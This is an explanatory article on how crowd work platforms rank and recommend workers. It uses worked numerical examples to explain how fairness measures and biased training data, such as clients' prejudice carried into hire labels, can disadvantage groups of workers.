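# How biased training data and design standards produce biased job recommendations on crowd work platforms

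## How do crowd work platforms decide who sees which job?

A crowd work platform is a website or app where many clients, either people or companies, post paid jobs for many independent workers to do. The jobs range from labelling one photograph to building a company's software. A large platform has too many jobs and workers for anyone to read through, so software narrows the choices for both workers and clients. *Platform work*, by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, includes this software in its definition and lists three parties to each match: the client, the worker and the platform's algorithm.

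A job recommendation is any automated choice of which jobs a worker sees or which workers a client sees, including filters and rankings as well as explicit suggestions. These choices determine a worker's exposure, meaning how often and how prominently the platform shows that worker to clients. Clients cannot hire workers they never see. If the data or rules behind the recommendations disadvantage women or members of one ethnic group, for example, those workers can lose jobs without any client rejecting them.

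### Three kinds of platform, and who works on them

Microtask platforms sell small online tasks, such as labelling an image or answering a survey, and usually pay per task. The best-known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and which Amazon closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). Researchers had used its workers for thousands of papers, so much of the published evidence on microtask work describes a platform that no longer exists. The Left (2024), a political group in the European Parliament, published a survey of microworkers in nine European countries. Women made up 41% of the respondents. About a third also held a permanent salaried job, and about a quarter did microtasks because they lacked other paid work.

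On freelance platforms, clients hire people for whole online projects, such as software, translation or design. Upwork is the most common example in this field. Eurofound's 2026 report, *Online platform work in the European Union*, gives the fullest recent picture of these workers. It is based on a survey of 3,830 people in 15 EU countries, run with the European Labour Authority. The survey was also open to microtask workers, but most respondents sold skilled professional services. Respondents were mostly male, highly educated and of prime working age. Men clustered in technical fields, while women more often did teaching, writing and translation. Respondents earned an average of about €20,000 a year from platforms, and foreign-born workers earned roughly €7,000 less than native-born ones. About half used platforms to supplement other income, and the rest relied mainly on platform income.

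Eurofound based those figures on convenience sampling, which means recruiting people who are easy to reach instead of drawing them at random, and aimed for 300 to 500 workers per country. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that we cannot simply apply the percentages to all platform workers. Even the finding that most workers are men may partly reflect who answered.

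The survey also left out the third kind of platform, local services, because it covered only online work. These platforms let clients book someone nearby to assemble furniture, clean a flat or move boxes. Taskrabbit is the standard example. Little is known about its workers, and the information comes largely from the company. Fortune (2022) reported that about a third of them were actors or musicians, and that 67% more people had set up worker accounts in the 2021 financial year than in the year before. Some had lost jobs in the pandemic. These reports don't break workers down by gender or race, which a study of bias would need first.

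### From posting to hire

Suppose a hotel owner posts a job on a freelance platform to have a mobile booking app built. Of the 5,000 people there who describe themselves as app developers, she will look at perhaps ten. Platforms differ in how they narrow the 5,000 to ten, but they follow much the same general sequence of steps.

First, an eligibility filter, set by either the client or the platform, removes workers before anyone compares them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) reports that clients on Mechanical Turk could restrict a task by workers' past approval rate, location and sex. Prolific, a platform for research studies, offered more than 100 demographic screeners. Less obviously, availability can also be a filter. Taskrabbit's *How Do I Get More Tasks?* explains that workers usually need three consecutive free hours in their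 calendar to appear in searches, so the rule tends to exclude people whose free time comes in shorter blocks. Suppose the hotel owner's filters leave 900 developers.

Candidate selection then cuts the 900 to a manageable pool, usually with a quick, rough test such as shared keywords. The pool is sometimes tiny, as with Upwork's "Quick invites" feature, which suggests up to eight freelancers based on the job post and lets the client message them all at once (Upwork, 2024).

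Next the software gives each remaining candidate a score. The basic score is an estimated probability:

score(worker, job) = P(hire | worker, job)

The score is an estimate of how likely it is that pairing this worker with this job ends in a hire, given what the platform has recorded about both. If three out of every hundred similar pairings in the past led to a hire, the score is about 0.03. A platform can instead predict another outcome, such as a click, an invitation or a good rating. The past outcome that the model learns to predict is called its label.

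Ranking puts the scores in order but discards the size of the gaps between them. A developer who scores 0.030 may be last on the first page, while one who scores 0.029 is first on the second, which the hotel owner may never reach. The second developer then gets much less exposure, even though the platform's estimates for the two are nearly the same.

The hotel owner then reads some profiles, perhaps talks to two or three people, and hires one. It is hard to tell from the outside how much the order of the list affects her choice. Taskrabbit's *How Search Ranking & Tasker Analytics Work*, a guide for workers, reports "a very clear correlation" between search position and the number of invitations a worker gets. But this is the company's account of its own data, and the correlation reflects both clients picking whoever is on top and the top workers tending to have the longer records and better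 reviews that clients like anyway.

After the job, the client leaves a rating, and the platform adds the hire and the rating to the data it uses for the next search. At Taskrabbit, most performance figures cover a rolling 30 days, so a bad month drops out of them, but reviews are permanent.

Clients on microtask platforms tend not to choose workers individually. A client with 10,000 images to label will not read profiles. She sets the filter, and the work goes to whoever passes it and gets there first, so who is selected depends mostly on the filter.

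### Two directions, and two alternatives

The hotel owner's search recommends workers to clients. Platforms also recommend jobs to workers, and some do both. Airtasker, a local services platform, has described how it orders the list of tasks that each worker sees. A model scores every job category for relevance, based on the tasks the worker has viewed, searched for and made offers on. The software combines that score with a second one for time and puts the task with the best combination at the top. Airtasker also scores and ranks the offers workers make on a task, and marks the highest as the "Top Offer" for the client. Workers on Airtasker therefore depend on two recommenders in a row. If the first rarely shows them suitable tasks, they make fewer offers for the second to rank.

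On an open list, such as Mechanical Turk's, every eligible worker can browse the same jobs and take one. Software still filters workers by eligibility and orders the list, but it makes no prediction about the individual worker. At the other extreme is automatic assignment, where the software gives a job to a particular worker, who has little or no say in which job it is.

Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), an article on the same survey of online workers, sorts respondents into four groups. Two groups, with 43% and 29% of respondents, had restricted freedom to pick their tasks, while the other two, with 14% each, chose for themselves. So for about seven in ten respondents, someone or something else largely decided which tasks they got. Apart from the sampling problem, this figure is limited because Eurofound counts "automatic or client-driven assignment" together. A freelancer who waits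 for clients to invite her and a worker who gets tasks from software can be in the same group, so the share of work that software alone assigns remains unknown.

### How the software computes a match

Three families of methods cover most of what a platform might use to produce scores.

Content-based matching compares job descriptions with worker profiles. If the hotel owner asks for experience with iPhone apps and payment systems, a developer who lists both is a better match than one who lists only the first. Newer versions compare meaning as well as exact words, so "iOS developer" counts as close to "iPhone apps". The method can match new workers as long as they have filled in their profiles. It also favors people who describe themselves in the words clients use.

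Collaborative filtering uses patterns in behaviour rather than descriptions. If two workers have applied for the same ten jobs and one of them applies for an eleventh, the software shows that job to the other. Similarly, clients who have hired similar people before are shown similar people again. This is convenient because nobody has to specify what the jobs or workers have in common, but it also means that there may be nobody who knows what they share.

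Learned ranking takes many recorded features at once and works out from past outcomes how much each should count. The features can include the results of the other two methods. In a simple version, the software multiplies each feature by a weight, adds everything up, and converts the sum into a probability:

P(hire | worker, job) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁ × (skill match) + b₂ × (jobs completed)

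Training adjusts the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ until the predicted probabilities fit the hires in the platform's records as closely as possible. Commercial systems use many more features and more complicated formulas, but they are trained on the same principle.

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula affects newcomers. Suppose b₀ is −5, b₁ is 2 and b₂ is 0.02. A developer with a perfect skill match (1) and 50 completed jobs gets z = −5 + 2 + 1 = −2, for a score of about 0.12. A developer with the same skills and no completed jobs gets z = −3, for a score of about 0.05. Her score is lower only because the formula treats a missing record as a low one.

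The cold start problem is the difficulty of recommending a worker or a job with little or no recorded history. It affects collaborative filtering most, because the method can't find similar workers for someone who has never applied for anything. Taskrabbit tells new workers that completing tasks will move them up the search results and that a higher position typically brings more invitations. New workers therefore typically get fewer invitations to the tasks they need to move up. A platform can reduce the problem by deliberately giving unproven workers some exposure. In an undated forum reply, Upwork told a freelancer that search results change over time "partly to allow more freelancers a chance to be discovered", but did not say how much of the change serves that purpose.

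The hire probability is a forecast of clients' hiring decisions, so a model can predict those decisions very well and still be a poor guide to who would do the job best.

### What platforms disclose about ranking

Most large platforms now tell workers something about how their rankings work, and EU law obliges many of them to explain their main criteria. Malt, a European freelance marketplace, has one of the clearer lists. It starts from the client's filters, keywords and area, then considers past clients' reviews and ratings and how reliably the freelancer responds to proposals.

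| Platform | What the software puts in order | Factors the company names |
|---|---|---|
| Taskrabbit | Workers, for clients | Availability, work area, job category, price, "business metrics" |
| Malt | Workers, for clients | Filters, keywords, area; then reviews, recommendations, ratings, response rate |
| Upwork | Workers, for clients | Skills, experience, platform ratings, "other elements" |
| Airtasker | Jobs, for workers | Tasks viewed, searches, past offers, time |

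Workers cannot predict much from a list of factors without weights. Taskrabbit gives a little more detail on price, saying that a worker's rate can count for more in cities with more competition, so the same price can lower one worker's rank by several places and barely affect another's. Upwork wrote in its forum reply that it cannot disclose the exact rules and that they are likely to change anyway. It does acknowledge that its Job Success Score, a summary of a freelancer's record on the platform, affects search rank, as Wang notes.

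These lists have become less informative because recent AI tools do more than sort. Upwork's assistant, Uma, is the best documented of these tools. Upwork (2025) says it began tailoring search suggestions that year to a client's active job posts and search history, so two clients who type the same words may get different suggestions. *Upwork Updates Spring 2026* (Ng and Jaffe, 2026) announced that Uma would draw up a shortlist within six hours for clients on the Basic plan, a service previously limited to the more expensive Business Plus plan. Uma also summarizes each freelancer's work history, and Upwork advertises that Uma interviews freelancers using the client's questions and scores every interview.

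In another test, Upwork lets Uma generate the search results themselves for a limited group of clients, who cannot switch it off. They can type filters in their own words, and Upwork's example is "Make sure they have great communication skills". Upwork says that Uma's explanations of why a freelancer fits draw on the profile description, skills, work history and client feedback. The company does not explain how Uma decides from these who communicates well.

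A shortlist saves the hotel owner time, but it makes rank matter more for the developers. On a long list, the owner can still reach the eleventh candidate with some effort, but she won't appear at all on a shortlist that stops at ten. The summaries also matter because they determine which parts of a candidate's record the client reads first.

### Research methods that microtask platforms left on the shelf

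Hettiachchi and his co-authors reviewed research on better ways to match workers with microtasks, starting from 747 records dating from 2010 onwards. The methods they describe estimate how accurate each worker is likely to be on a given kind of task, using past work, questions with known answers, short cognitive tests, or traces of behaviour such as clicking speed. They then assign tasks based on these estimates. Some methods assign individual questions, for example by sending a hard image to a worker who is good at hard images.

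Commercial platforms had adopted little of this research by 2021. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that the platforms offered clients much simpler tools: qualifications on Mechanical Turk, hand-picked worker groups on Microworkers, and demographic screeners on Prolific. Toloka went furthest, with skill scores that updated automatically and rules that could block a worker whose score fell too low. The survey suggests two reasons for the gap. Many of the research methods work for only one type of task, so platforms have little incentive to build them in. Clients also face the cold-start problem, since they often have no past data on workers when they post a job.

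The finding covers only the tools that platforms made available to clients, a limit that matters for any study of bias. Companies such as Scale and Appen, which take over a client's whole project and organise the crowd themselves, also assigned tasks by their own methods and did not publish the details.

The 2021 survey is partly out of date. It described hiring on Upwork, Freelancer and Fiverr as manual, with clients looking through the candidates who had applied. Upwork's Uma has since automated much of that work by producing shortlists. Mechanical Turk is gone, but other microtask platforms remain. Upwork's tools serve freelance projects, so they are not evidence that these platforms have also adopted the research methods. The survey's finding about them describes 2021 and may not hold now.

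## When is an unequal recommendation a biased one?

Whichever method a platform uses, it will rarely recommend every group of workers at the same rate. A disparity is a difference between groups in the results they get, and anyone with the data can find it by counting. A disparity is a bias only if nothing acceptable justifies it or if group membership itself causes it. Suppose women on a freelance platform appear in fewer searches for app developers than men do. The count could be the same whether fewer women there offer app development or the ranking puts them below men with the same skills.

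A ranking can also be biased even when it recommends men and women at equal rates. If the women on a platform are better qualified on average but the ranking places them below equally qualified men, the two effects can cancel out.

Researchers have proposed competing formulas for judging whether a difference in recommendations is justified. The formulas differ mainly in which workers they compare and in what counts as a reason for unequal results.

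### Equal rates, overall or among good workers

On a hypothetical platform, 1,000 workers are looking for the same kind of job, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. Half of each group is good at the work, so there are 300 good workers in A and 200 in B. The platform recommends 100 of these good workers, 70 from A and 30 from B.

Demographic parity is the condition that the platform recommends both groups at equal rates:

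P(recommended | A) = P(recommended | B)

Here the rates are 70/600, or 11.7%, and 30/400, or 7.5%, so the platform fails this test. The test rests on the moral idea that no group has a prior claim to the available work. It ignores information about who is good at the work, which is an advantage if that information is unreliable and a drawback if it is sound.

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to measure such a gap. One is the difference between the rates, here 4.2 percentage points. The other is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.64, which is below the 0.8 minimum in a well-known American rule of thumb. The difference can mislead when rates are low, as they usually are on a big platform. If the same 100 recommendations went to a pool of 100,000 workers with the same mix, the difference would shrink to 0.04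 percentage points, but the ratio would still be 0.64.

Demographic parity can apply to the jobs a platform recommends to workers. For example, the jobs shown to men and to women might have to offer the same average salary. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (Kumar et al., 2023), a survey of research up to May 2023, found that demographic parity was the most common definition of fairness. According to the survey, it is easy to adapt to recommendations because it leaves out the quality of the match.

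Equal opportunity brings quality back in. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and it compares only the workers who are good at the job:

P(recommended | good, A) = P(recommended | good, B)

In the example, the platform recommends 70 of the 300 good workers in A, or 23.3%, and 30 of the 200 in B, or 15%, so it fails this test too. The test reflects the moral idea that equally qualified people should have an equal chance, while the platform owes no such chance to people who can't do the work. The same paper defines a stricter condition, equalized odds, which also requires equal recommendation rates among workers who are not good, so that a platform can't make its mistakes mostly in one group's favour.

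So far, a split of 60 and 40 would satisfy both measures, because it would include 10% of each group and 20% of the good workers in each.

### How the two measures come apart

Now suppose that only 120 of the 400 workers in B are good, while A still has 300 good workers out of 600. The table shows three ways to hand out the 100 recommendations.

| Who the platform recommends | Overall rate, A and B | Rate among good workers, A and B |
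|---|---|---|
| 60 good workers in A, 40 good workers in B | 10% and 10% | 20% and 33.3% |
| 70 good workers in A, 30 good workers in B | 11.7% and 7.5% | 23.3% and 25% |
| 60 good workers in A, 24 good workers in B, 16 other workers in B | 10% and 10% | 20% and 20% |

The 60/40 split still gives demographic parity, but a good worker in A now has a much lower chance than a good worker in B. The 70/30 split comes close to equal opportunity and fails demographic parity. No other split among good workers fixes this. As long as the platform recommends only good workers, each group's overall rate is a simple product:

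overall rate = share of the group that is good × rate among its good workers

The share of good workers is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. If only good workers are recommended, and at the same rate in both groups, the overall recommendation rate in B must be 0.6 times the rate in A.

In the last row of the table, the platform satisfies both measures by recommending 16 workers in B who are not good at the job. Clients get worse matches, and those 16 workers risk bad reviews. The platform also violates equalized odds, because it recommends 5.7% of the unsuitable workers in B and none of those in A.

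The 70/30 split should worry anyone auditing a platform. It failed both measures when B had 200 good workers, but it nearly satisfies equal opportunity when B has 120, although the platform has done the same thing. The result depends on how many workers in B are good, which a platform never observes directly. It has labels such as ratings and past hires. If B has 200 good workers but only 120 of them are recorded as good, an auditor who trusts the records will find rates of 23.3% for A and 25% for B, and pass a system whose true rates are 23.3% and 15%.

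So the choice between the measures isn't purely technical. Fabris and colleagues connect it to people's worldviews, particularly how much they attribute recorded differences between groups to measurement errors and unjust social structures. If the figure of 120 is an error, demographic parity is the safer check. If it is accurate, equal opportunity treats workers alike according to what they can do now. But the figure may be accurate because workers in B had less access to training, in which case equal opportunity leaves the inherited gap in place. Someone who wants platforms to help close that gap has a reason to prefer demographic parity even with perfect data.

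### Scores that mean the same for everyone

Calibration concerns the score that the platform computes before it recommends anyone. A score that estimates the chance that a worker is good is calibrated if it is right on average at every level, in each group:

P(good | score = s, A) = P(good | score = s, B) = s

On one view of fairness, a score should carry the same information for everyone. For instance, 90% of the workers with a score of 0.9 should turn out to be good, whichever group they belong to. Otherwise, clients would have a reason to discount one group's scores.

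A calibrated score can still fail both of the earlier measures. Keep the 300 good workers in A and the 120 in B, and suppose the model gives every worker either 0.9 or 0.1:

| Group | Workers scoring 0.9 | Good workers among them | Workers scoring 0.1 | Good workers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 270 | 300 | 30 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 300 | 30 |

If the platform recommends everyone with a score of 0.9, it reaches half of group A and a quarter of group B. It misses 30 of the 300 good workers in A and 30 of the 120 in B, so it finds 90% of the good workers in A but only 75% of those in B. Each score is accurate on average, so a calibration check would not detect this gap.

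Scores can also be calibrated when a model has much less information about one group. In the earlier case, where half of each group is good, if the platform has long records for A but none for B, it can give workers in A scores of 0.9 or 0.1, while everyone in B gets 0.5. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but all of the top 100 places go to A. This is the cold start problem affecting a whole group. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) examines rankings where scores are more informative for some groups than others. One of its comparisons used two groups with the same expected number of suitable candidates. Rankings built with FA\*IR, which guarantees a protected group a minimum share of the top places, still included far fewer suitable candidates from one group.

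A coarser check is possible when there are too few workers at each score level. Mean error difference, a measure Fabris and colleagues include, subtracts each worker's predicted score from the actual outcome, averages the results within each group, and compares the averages. If workers in B have an average score of 0.25 but 30% of them turn out to be good, the model underrates B by five percentage points on average. Errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out, so a small difference between groups doesn't establish calibration.

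### Exposure and small differences in merit

All of these measures treat a recommendation as something a worker either gets or doesn't. In a ranked list, however, first place and tenth place are very different. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, count the attention that comes with each position. A worker's exposure is the attention at each position, multiplied by the probability that the worker appears there:

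exposure(worker) = Σⱼ P(worker at position j) × vⱼ, where vⱼ = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

Position 1 has a weight of 1, position 3 has 0.5 and position 6 about 0.36. These weights are based on a standard assumption about how attention declines down a list, and a platform could replace them with measurements of what its own clients look at.

Singh and Joachims give an example of six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. If the software sorts them by score, the men take the top three places. Their average exposure is 0.71, against 0.39 for the women. Singh and Joachims put the women's shortfall at 30%, but their formula gives 45%. Either way, a difference of 0.03 in average relevance leads to a far larger difference in the chance of being seen.

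Fairness of exposure comes in more than one version. The simplest is demographic parity again, with average exposure in place of the recommendation rate. Another makes exposure proportional to merit, here each group's average relevance:

exposure(A) / merit(A) = exposure(B) / merit(B)

Under this rule, the women should get about 96% as much exposure as the men, instead of the 55% they get from plain sorting. The rule rests on the moral idea that a slightly better candidate deserves only slightly more attention. The software applies it by showing different orders to different clients, with probabilities chosen to produce the intended exposure.

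How much equal exposure hurts clients depends on how close the candidates are in relevance. In this example, it lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by only 0.4%. Singh and Joachims then considered a case where the women's relevance was between 0.01 and 0.03. Equal exposure would still produce the same mixed ranking, and about every second person on the list would be someone almost no employer wanted.

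Proportional exposure avoids that result, but it depends on accurate merit scores. Relevance in this example means the share of employers who find an applicant suitable. Singh and Joachims note that the men's three-point lead could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, but set that problem aside. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that most measures that consider merit also assume the score is accurate.

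*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) raises a different objection, that exposure is worth more in some rankings than in others. Even when exposure is proportional to merit, some of the people ranked can have a lot of envy, meaning that they would be much better off with someone else's positions. A translator gains little from ranking high in searches by clients who want a web developer, even if it brings her total exposure up to the right level. The paper therefore proposes judging rankings by their impact on the people ranked, such as the clicks or hires they get.

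### Changing one trait and nothing else

The matched-profile test compares two profiles that are the same except for a protected characteristic. If x stands for everything else in the profile, the condition is:

score(x, A) = score(x, B)

The moral idea is that the characteristic itself should make no difference. This idea comes closest to the everyday meaning of discrimination, and it is a form of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. For rankings, Kumar and co-authors describe a looser version in which similar candidates should appear near each other on the list.

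An outsider can run this test without knowing how a model works or who is good at the job. Fabris and colleagues cite experiments in which employers contacted black applicants less often than otherwise identical white applicants. Researchers have since used matched profiles to audit job boards.

A system can pass a matched-pair test and still produce a large disparity. Suppose a ranking system lowers the score of anyone with a gap in their work history. A man and a woman with the same gap get the same score, so the test detects no difference, but more women have such gaps because they do more of the caregiving. The test can't settle whether a platform may penalize gaps, because both profiles contain the same one.

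Testing for bias with pairs of identical profiles gets harder when workers belong to several groups at once. Amer-Yahia (2020), in *Humans in Online Job Markets*, compares each group with others that differ from it in only one attribute, so she would compare black women with black men, white women and Asian women. This can reveal a disadvantage that would be hidden by averaging in separate figures for gender and race. But the real workers in these groups may also differ in skills and experience, so the comparison is weaker evidence about cause than a pair of identical profiles.

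Job seekers have complaints that none of these formulas cover. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied posts about unfair treatment from a large Reddit forum on jobs. People complained about discrimination over traits that the law doesn't protect, about recruiters misreading their qualifications, and about how little power they had in the process. The posts come from people who chose to write about a grievance, so they don't show how common each complaint is, but they suggest that equalizing rates would leave much of the dissatisfaction unresolved.

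### An axiom for task assignment, and a hard case

Most of this work focused on hiring or search engines, but *Fairness and Transparency in Crowdsourcing* (Borromeo et al., 2017) specifically addresses crowd work. It proposes axioms, or basic conditions that a fair platform should meet, for how the platform assigns tasks, how workers complete them and how much workers earn. It also proposes transparency axioms and discusses how a platform could enforce and evaluate both kinds.

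In task assignment, treating like workers alike means that similar workers should have access to the same tasks. This rule does not require a list of protected groups, and it would apply to a microtask platform's filters as much as to a ranking, but it is difficult to define which workers are similar.

Suppose two translators are equally good, but one has finished 200 jobs with excellent reviews and the other joined last week. If similarity includes a worker's record, they are not similar, and the platform may keep jobs from the newcomer even if the first translator got her early jobs through a biased ranking. If similarity means skill alone, both should have access, but the platform has no evidence yet of the newcomer's skill, and its clients bear the risk. The rule alone doesn't determine which reading is right. A platform with an open list could let both translators see the job and apply,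 and leave the client to weigh their records.

That solution fails where the software assigns each job to one person, because two couriers can't deliver the same parcel. For this situation, *Fair Task Allocation in Crowdsourced Delivery* (2018) uses a ratio for each worker:

assignment ratio = total reward of tasks assigned to her / total reward of tasks she accepted

A courier who says yes to €100 worth of deliveries and gets €40 worth has a ratio of 0.4. Another who says yes to €50 worth and also gets €40 worth has a ratio of 0.8, so by this measure the first courier is worse off, although they earn the same. The measure is based on the idea that work should be proportional to a person's willingness to do it. But a courier who can accept only one €5 delivery, and gets it, has a perfect ratio of 1. Her low income isn't treated as unfair, even if she can't accept more because she has to collect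 her children from school.

### Is a fully explained gap a bias?

Pay on the ride-hailing platform Uber is a real example of this problem. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) analysed data on more than a million US drivers and found that women earned about 7% less than men. They attributed the whole gap to three factors: experience on the platform, because drivers learn to earn more as they go; where people drove, which depended mostly on where they lived and to a lesser extent on safety; and driving speed.

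Marginal Revolution's *The Uber Pay Gap* (2018), an economics blog post about an earlier version of the study, concluded that the gap was "not discrimination". There is a good case for that answer. Uber's algorithm did not use gender, and Uber set pay with a published formula based on the time and distance of each trip. Nobody negotiated, and riders gave men and women roughly equal ratings. A man and a woman with the same experience who drove in the same places at the same speed could expect the same earnings, so the system passes something close to a matched-profile test. Drivers who complete more trips in an hour also provide more of the service riders pay for. Paying women more per trip to close the gap would mean paying people differently for the same work because of their gender.

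The opposing case starts from the fact that explaining a difference between groups does not justify it. Fabris and colleagues call a measure conditional if it allows group differences that come from an acceptable set of variables, and someone has to decide which variables are acceptable. They warn against automatically treating apparent choices as fair grounds. One of their examples is that women tend to search for work closer to home, possibly because of household duties and childcare. Cook and colleagues themselves write of "preferences and constraints" over where to work. A woman who avoids a well-paid area at night because she fears assault loses income for a reason that doesn't affect most men, and a formula that ignores gender does not make up any of that loss.

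The two answers partly address different questions. On this evidence, the pay formula is not biased in the sense of treating women differently from men in the same position. The gap could still be unfair, and Uber might be able to reduce it, since better protection for drivers might open up areas that women now avoid. The three factors also need to be judged separately, because safety is the hardest to accept as a woman's free choice, while speed is the easiest to defend as a reason for higher pay, at least within the speed limit.

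Experience is the most important factor in job recommendations, but the Uber result doesn't easily apply to freelance platforms. Uber drivers with more experience earned more because they had learned how to. A freelance platform that adds points for completed jobs raises a worker's rank whether or not she learned anything from them. To defend the resulting gap in rank in the same way, the platform would have to show that workers with more completed jobs do better work, and that workers with fewer had a fair chance to get jobs.

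## How does skewed training data disadvantage some workers?

The models that score workers learn from a platform's records of past searches, hires and ratings. Four problems in those records can put some workers at a disadvantage to others who are equally good, and collecting more records doesn't solve most of these problems.

| Problem in the records | Effect on the model | Would more of the same records help? |
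|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | It can't separate the group's best workers from the rest | Usually |
| Label bias | Its scores include clients' prejudice | No |
| Missing outcomes | It has no results for workers whom clients never saw | No, it needs records of those workers |
| Old patterns of who did which job | It favours people who resemble past hires | No, though newer records might |

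### Too few examples of a group

Suppose clients hire a good app developer 20% of the time they see one, whether the developer belongs to group A or group B. If a platform has shown clients good developers from group A 1,000 times, the hire rate in its records will probably be between 17.5% and 22.5%. If it has shown them good developers from group B only 25 times, the recorded rate will probably be between 4% and 36%. The estimate for B is as likely to be too high as too low, so this error alone doesn't consistently favour either group.

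The more consistent disadvantage comes from how models handle limited data. Many models pull uncertain estimates towards an average so that a few cases don't have too much influence. Everyone in a group can then get the same middling score and miss the top of the list, as in the earlier example, where everyone in group B scored 0.5.

In a college admissions example from *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, 1,000 majority applicants score 90% and all 2,000 minority applicants score 10%. About 200 of the minority applicants are good enough, but reviewers fill all 500 places before reaching any of them.

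How far more data would help depends on where the errors come from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the difference in a model's error between two groups into three parts:

gap in error = |difference in variance + difference in misfit + difference in noise|

Variance is the error that comes from happening to train on one sample of people instead of another. Misfit, which statisticians call bias, arises when a model is too simple to describe one of the groups. Noise is whatever the recorded features can't explain. Chen and colleagues describe how a group's error falls as the number of examples, n, grows:

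error(n) = α × n^−β + δ

The first term shrinks as the platform collects more examples. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves it. The second term, δ, stays the same because it consists of noise and any remaining misfit.

More examples therefore help reduce variance, but reducing noise requires new kinds of information about each person. This matters on job platforms because, as Fabris and colleagues point out, frequent users tend to have full profiles while occasional users have gaps in theirs. Adding a thousand more half-empty profiles would do little to help the model predict which of their owners can program, but adding skills test results or work samples might. Chen and colleagues also leave historical bias in the labels out of their analysis, so their remedy assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct.

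### Clients' prejudice in the label

Label bias occurs when the gap between a recorded outcome and the quality it stands for differs systematically by group. If the label is a hire, it reflects everything that influences clients, including prejudice. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), recruitment agency staff who deal with customers described some who stated preferences about candidates' age or gender, and commonly ones who did not want new graduates or people close to retirement. When such a customer hires someone, the records show an ordinary successful hire.

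Labels that seem more objective can also disadvantage some workers. Some employers train models to predict how long a person will stay in a job. Fabris and colleagues note that women and black, disabled and transgender workers are more likely to face harassment at work and may leave sooner as a result. A model trained on length of stay would then give these workers lower scores because of that harassment.

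Label bias is hard to measure because nobody has a record of true quality to compare the labels with. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, avoided this problem by using data from an earlier experiment. Researchers had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés, with comparable skills and experience but different ages, to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the résumés were otherwise comparable, the five-point gap measures the label bias. Changing only about 400 labels in each age group, or 2% of the records, would equalize the two rates.

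Sariola and colleagues then trained models on these callbacks and tried a common fix, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until the two age groups had equal callback rates. The models looked close to fair when tested against the recorded callbacks, but when tested against labels corrected for age discrimination, they wrongly selected younger and older applicants at rates that differed by about 10 percentage points. The corrected labels are estimates, because the experiment shows how many callbacks depended on age but not which ones.

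### How sorting turns a small gap into exclusion

The earlier example of a platform with 300 good workers in group A and 200 in group B can show how label bias affects a ranking. Suppose all 500 are equally good, but some clients are prejudiced. Clients who see a good worker hire that worker with a probability of 0.20 if the worker is from A and 0.16 if the worker is from B. The model can tell the groups apart, either from a recorded characteristic or from other data that carries the same information. With enough past hires to learn from, it correctly predicts hiring probabilities of 0.20 and 0.16.

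When a client searches, the software sorts the good workers by score and shows ten per page. Everyone on the first 30 pages is from A, and the first worker from B appears on page 31.

If clients saw everyone equally often, prejudice would lead them to hire workers from B at 0.8 times the rate for A, which just meets the American four-fifths rule of thumb. But clients who stop at the first page of the sorted list hire nobody from B, so the ranking eliminates the four in five hires that would have remained despite prejudice.

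Platforms have a reason to sort this way. Under what Singh and Joachims call the Probability Ranking Principle, putting the most likely matches first gives the searcher the most benefit. But the benefit here is small. If the client decides on each worker separately, a list of ten workers from group A leads to 2 hires on average, while a list of six from A and four from B, which matches the pool, leads to 1.84. Listing only workers from A gains the platform 0.16 hires per list and leaves group B with no places.

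Scores on a real platform would also vary within each group, because workers differ in things such as price and experience, but workers from B could still be heavily underrepresented. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04, equal to the gap between the groups. Out of ten places, workers from B would then get about 0.4 on average, compared with the four that would match their share of the good workers.

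In *Help Wanted*, a report on hiring software, Rieke and Bogen (2018) warn that recruiters may also put too much weight on scores or ranks that look precise.

### Why accuracy is no defence

A platform that ran this ranking could truthfully say that its model was accurate. A model that can't tell the groups apart would give all 500 workers the average score of 0.184, and if the software ordered ties at random, about four of the ten places would go to B. A common way to measure accuracy is to square the difference between each prediction and the result, counting a hire as 1 and no hire as 0, and then average the squares. By that measure, the model that excludes B is better by about a quarter of one percent, so a company that simply picked the more accurate model would choose it.

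More data would make things worse for B. With few records, random error would sometimes hide or reverse the gap between 0.20 and 0.16, but with millions, the model would estimate both numbers almost perfectly and put A first every time.

The résumé experiment raises the same problem. Sariola and colleagues point out that a model that prefers younger applicants can appear more accurate because it is tested against the decisions of employers who shared that preference.

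Fairness checks that depend on merit scores can also fail for this reason. If an auditor measured merit by hire probability, proportional exposure would give workers from B only 80% as much attention as equally good workers from A. This would be much better than being listed on page 31, but the measure of merit would still include the clients' prejudice.

### Customer ratings and the company's decisions

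Rosenblat, Levy and colleagues (2016) argue in *Discriminating Tastes* that ratings can carry customers' prejudice into a company's decisions. This is a risk even though ratings, which clients give after seeing the work, may seem a better label than hires. In their case study of Uber, passengers rated drivers from one to five stars, and drivers needed an average of about 4.6, typically over their last 500 rated trips. Drivers below the local target risked losing access to the app.

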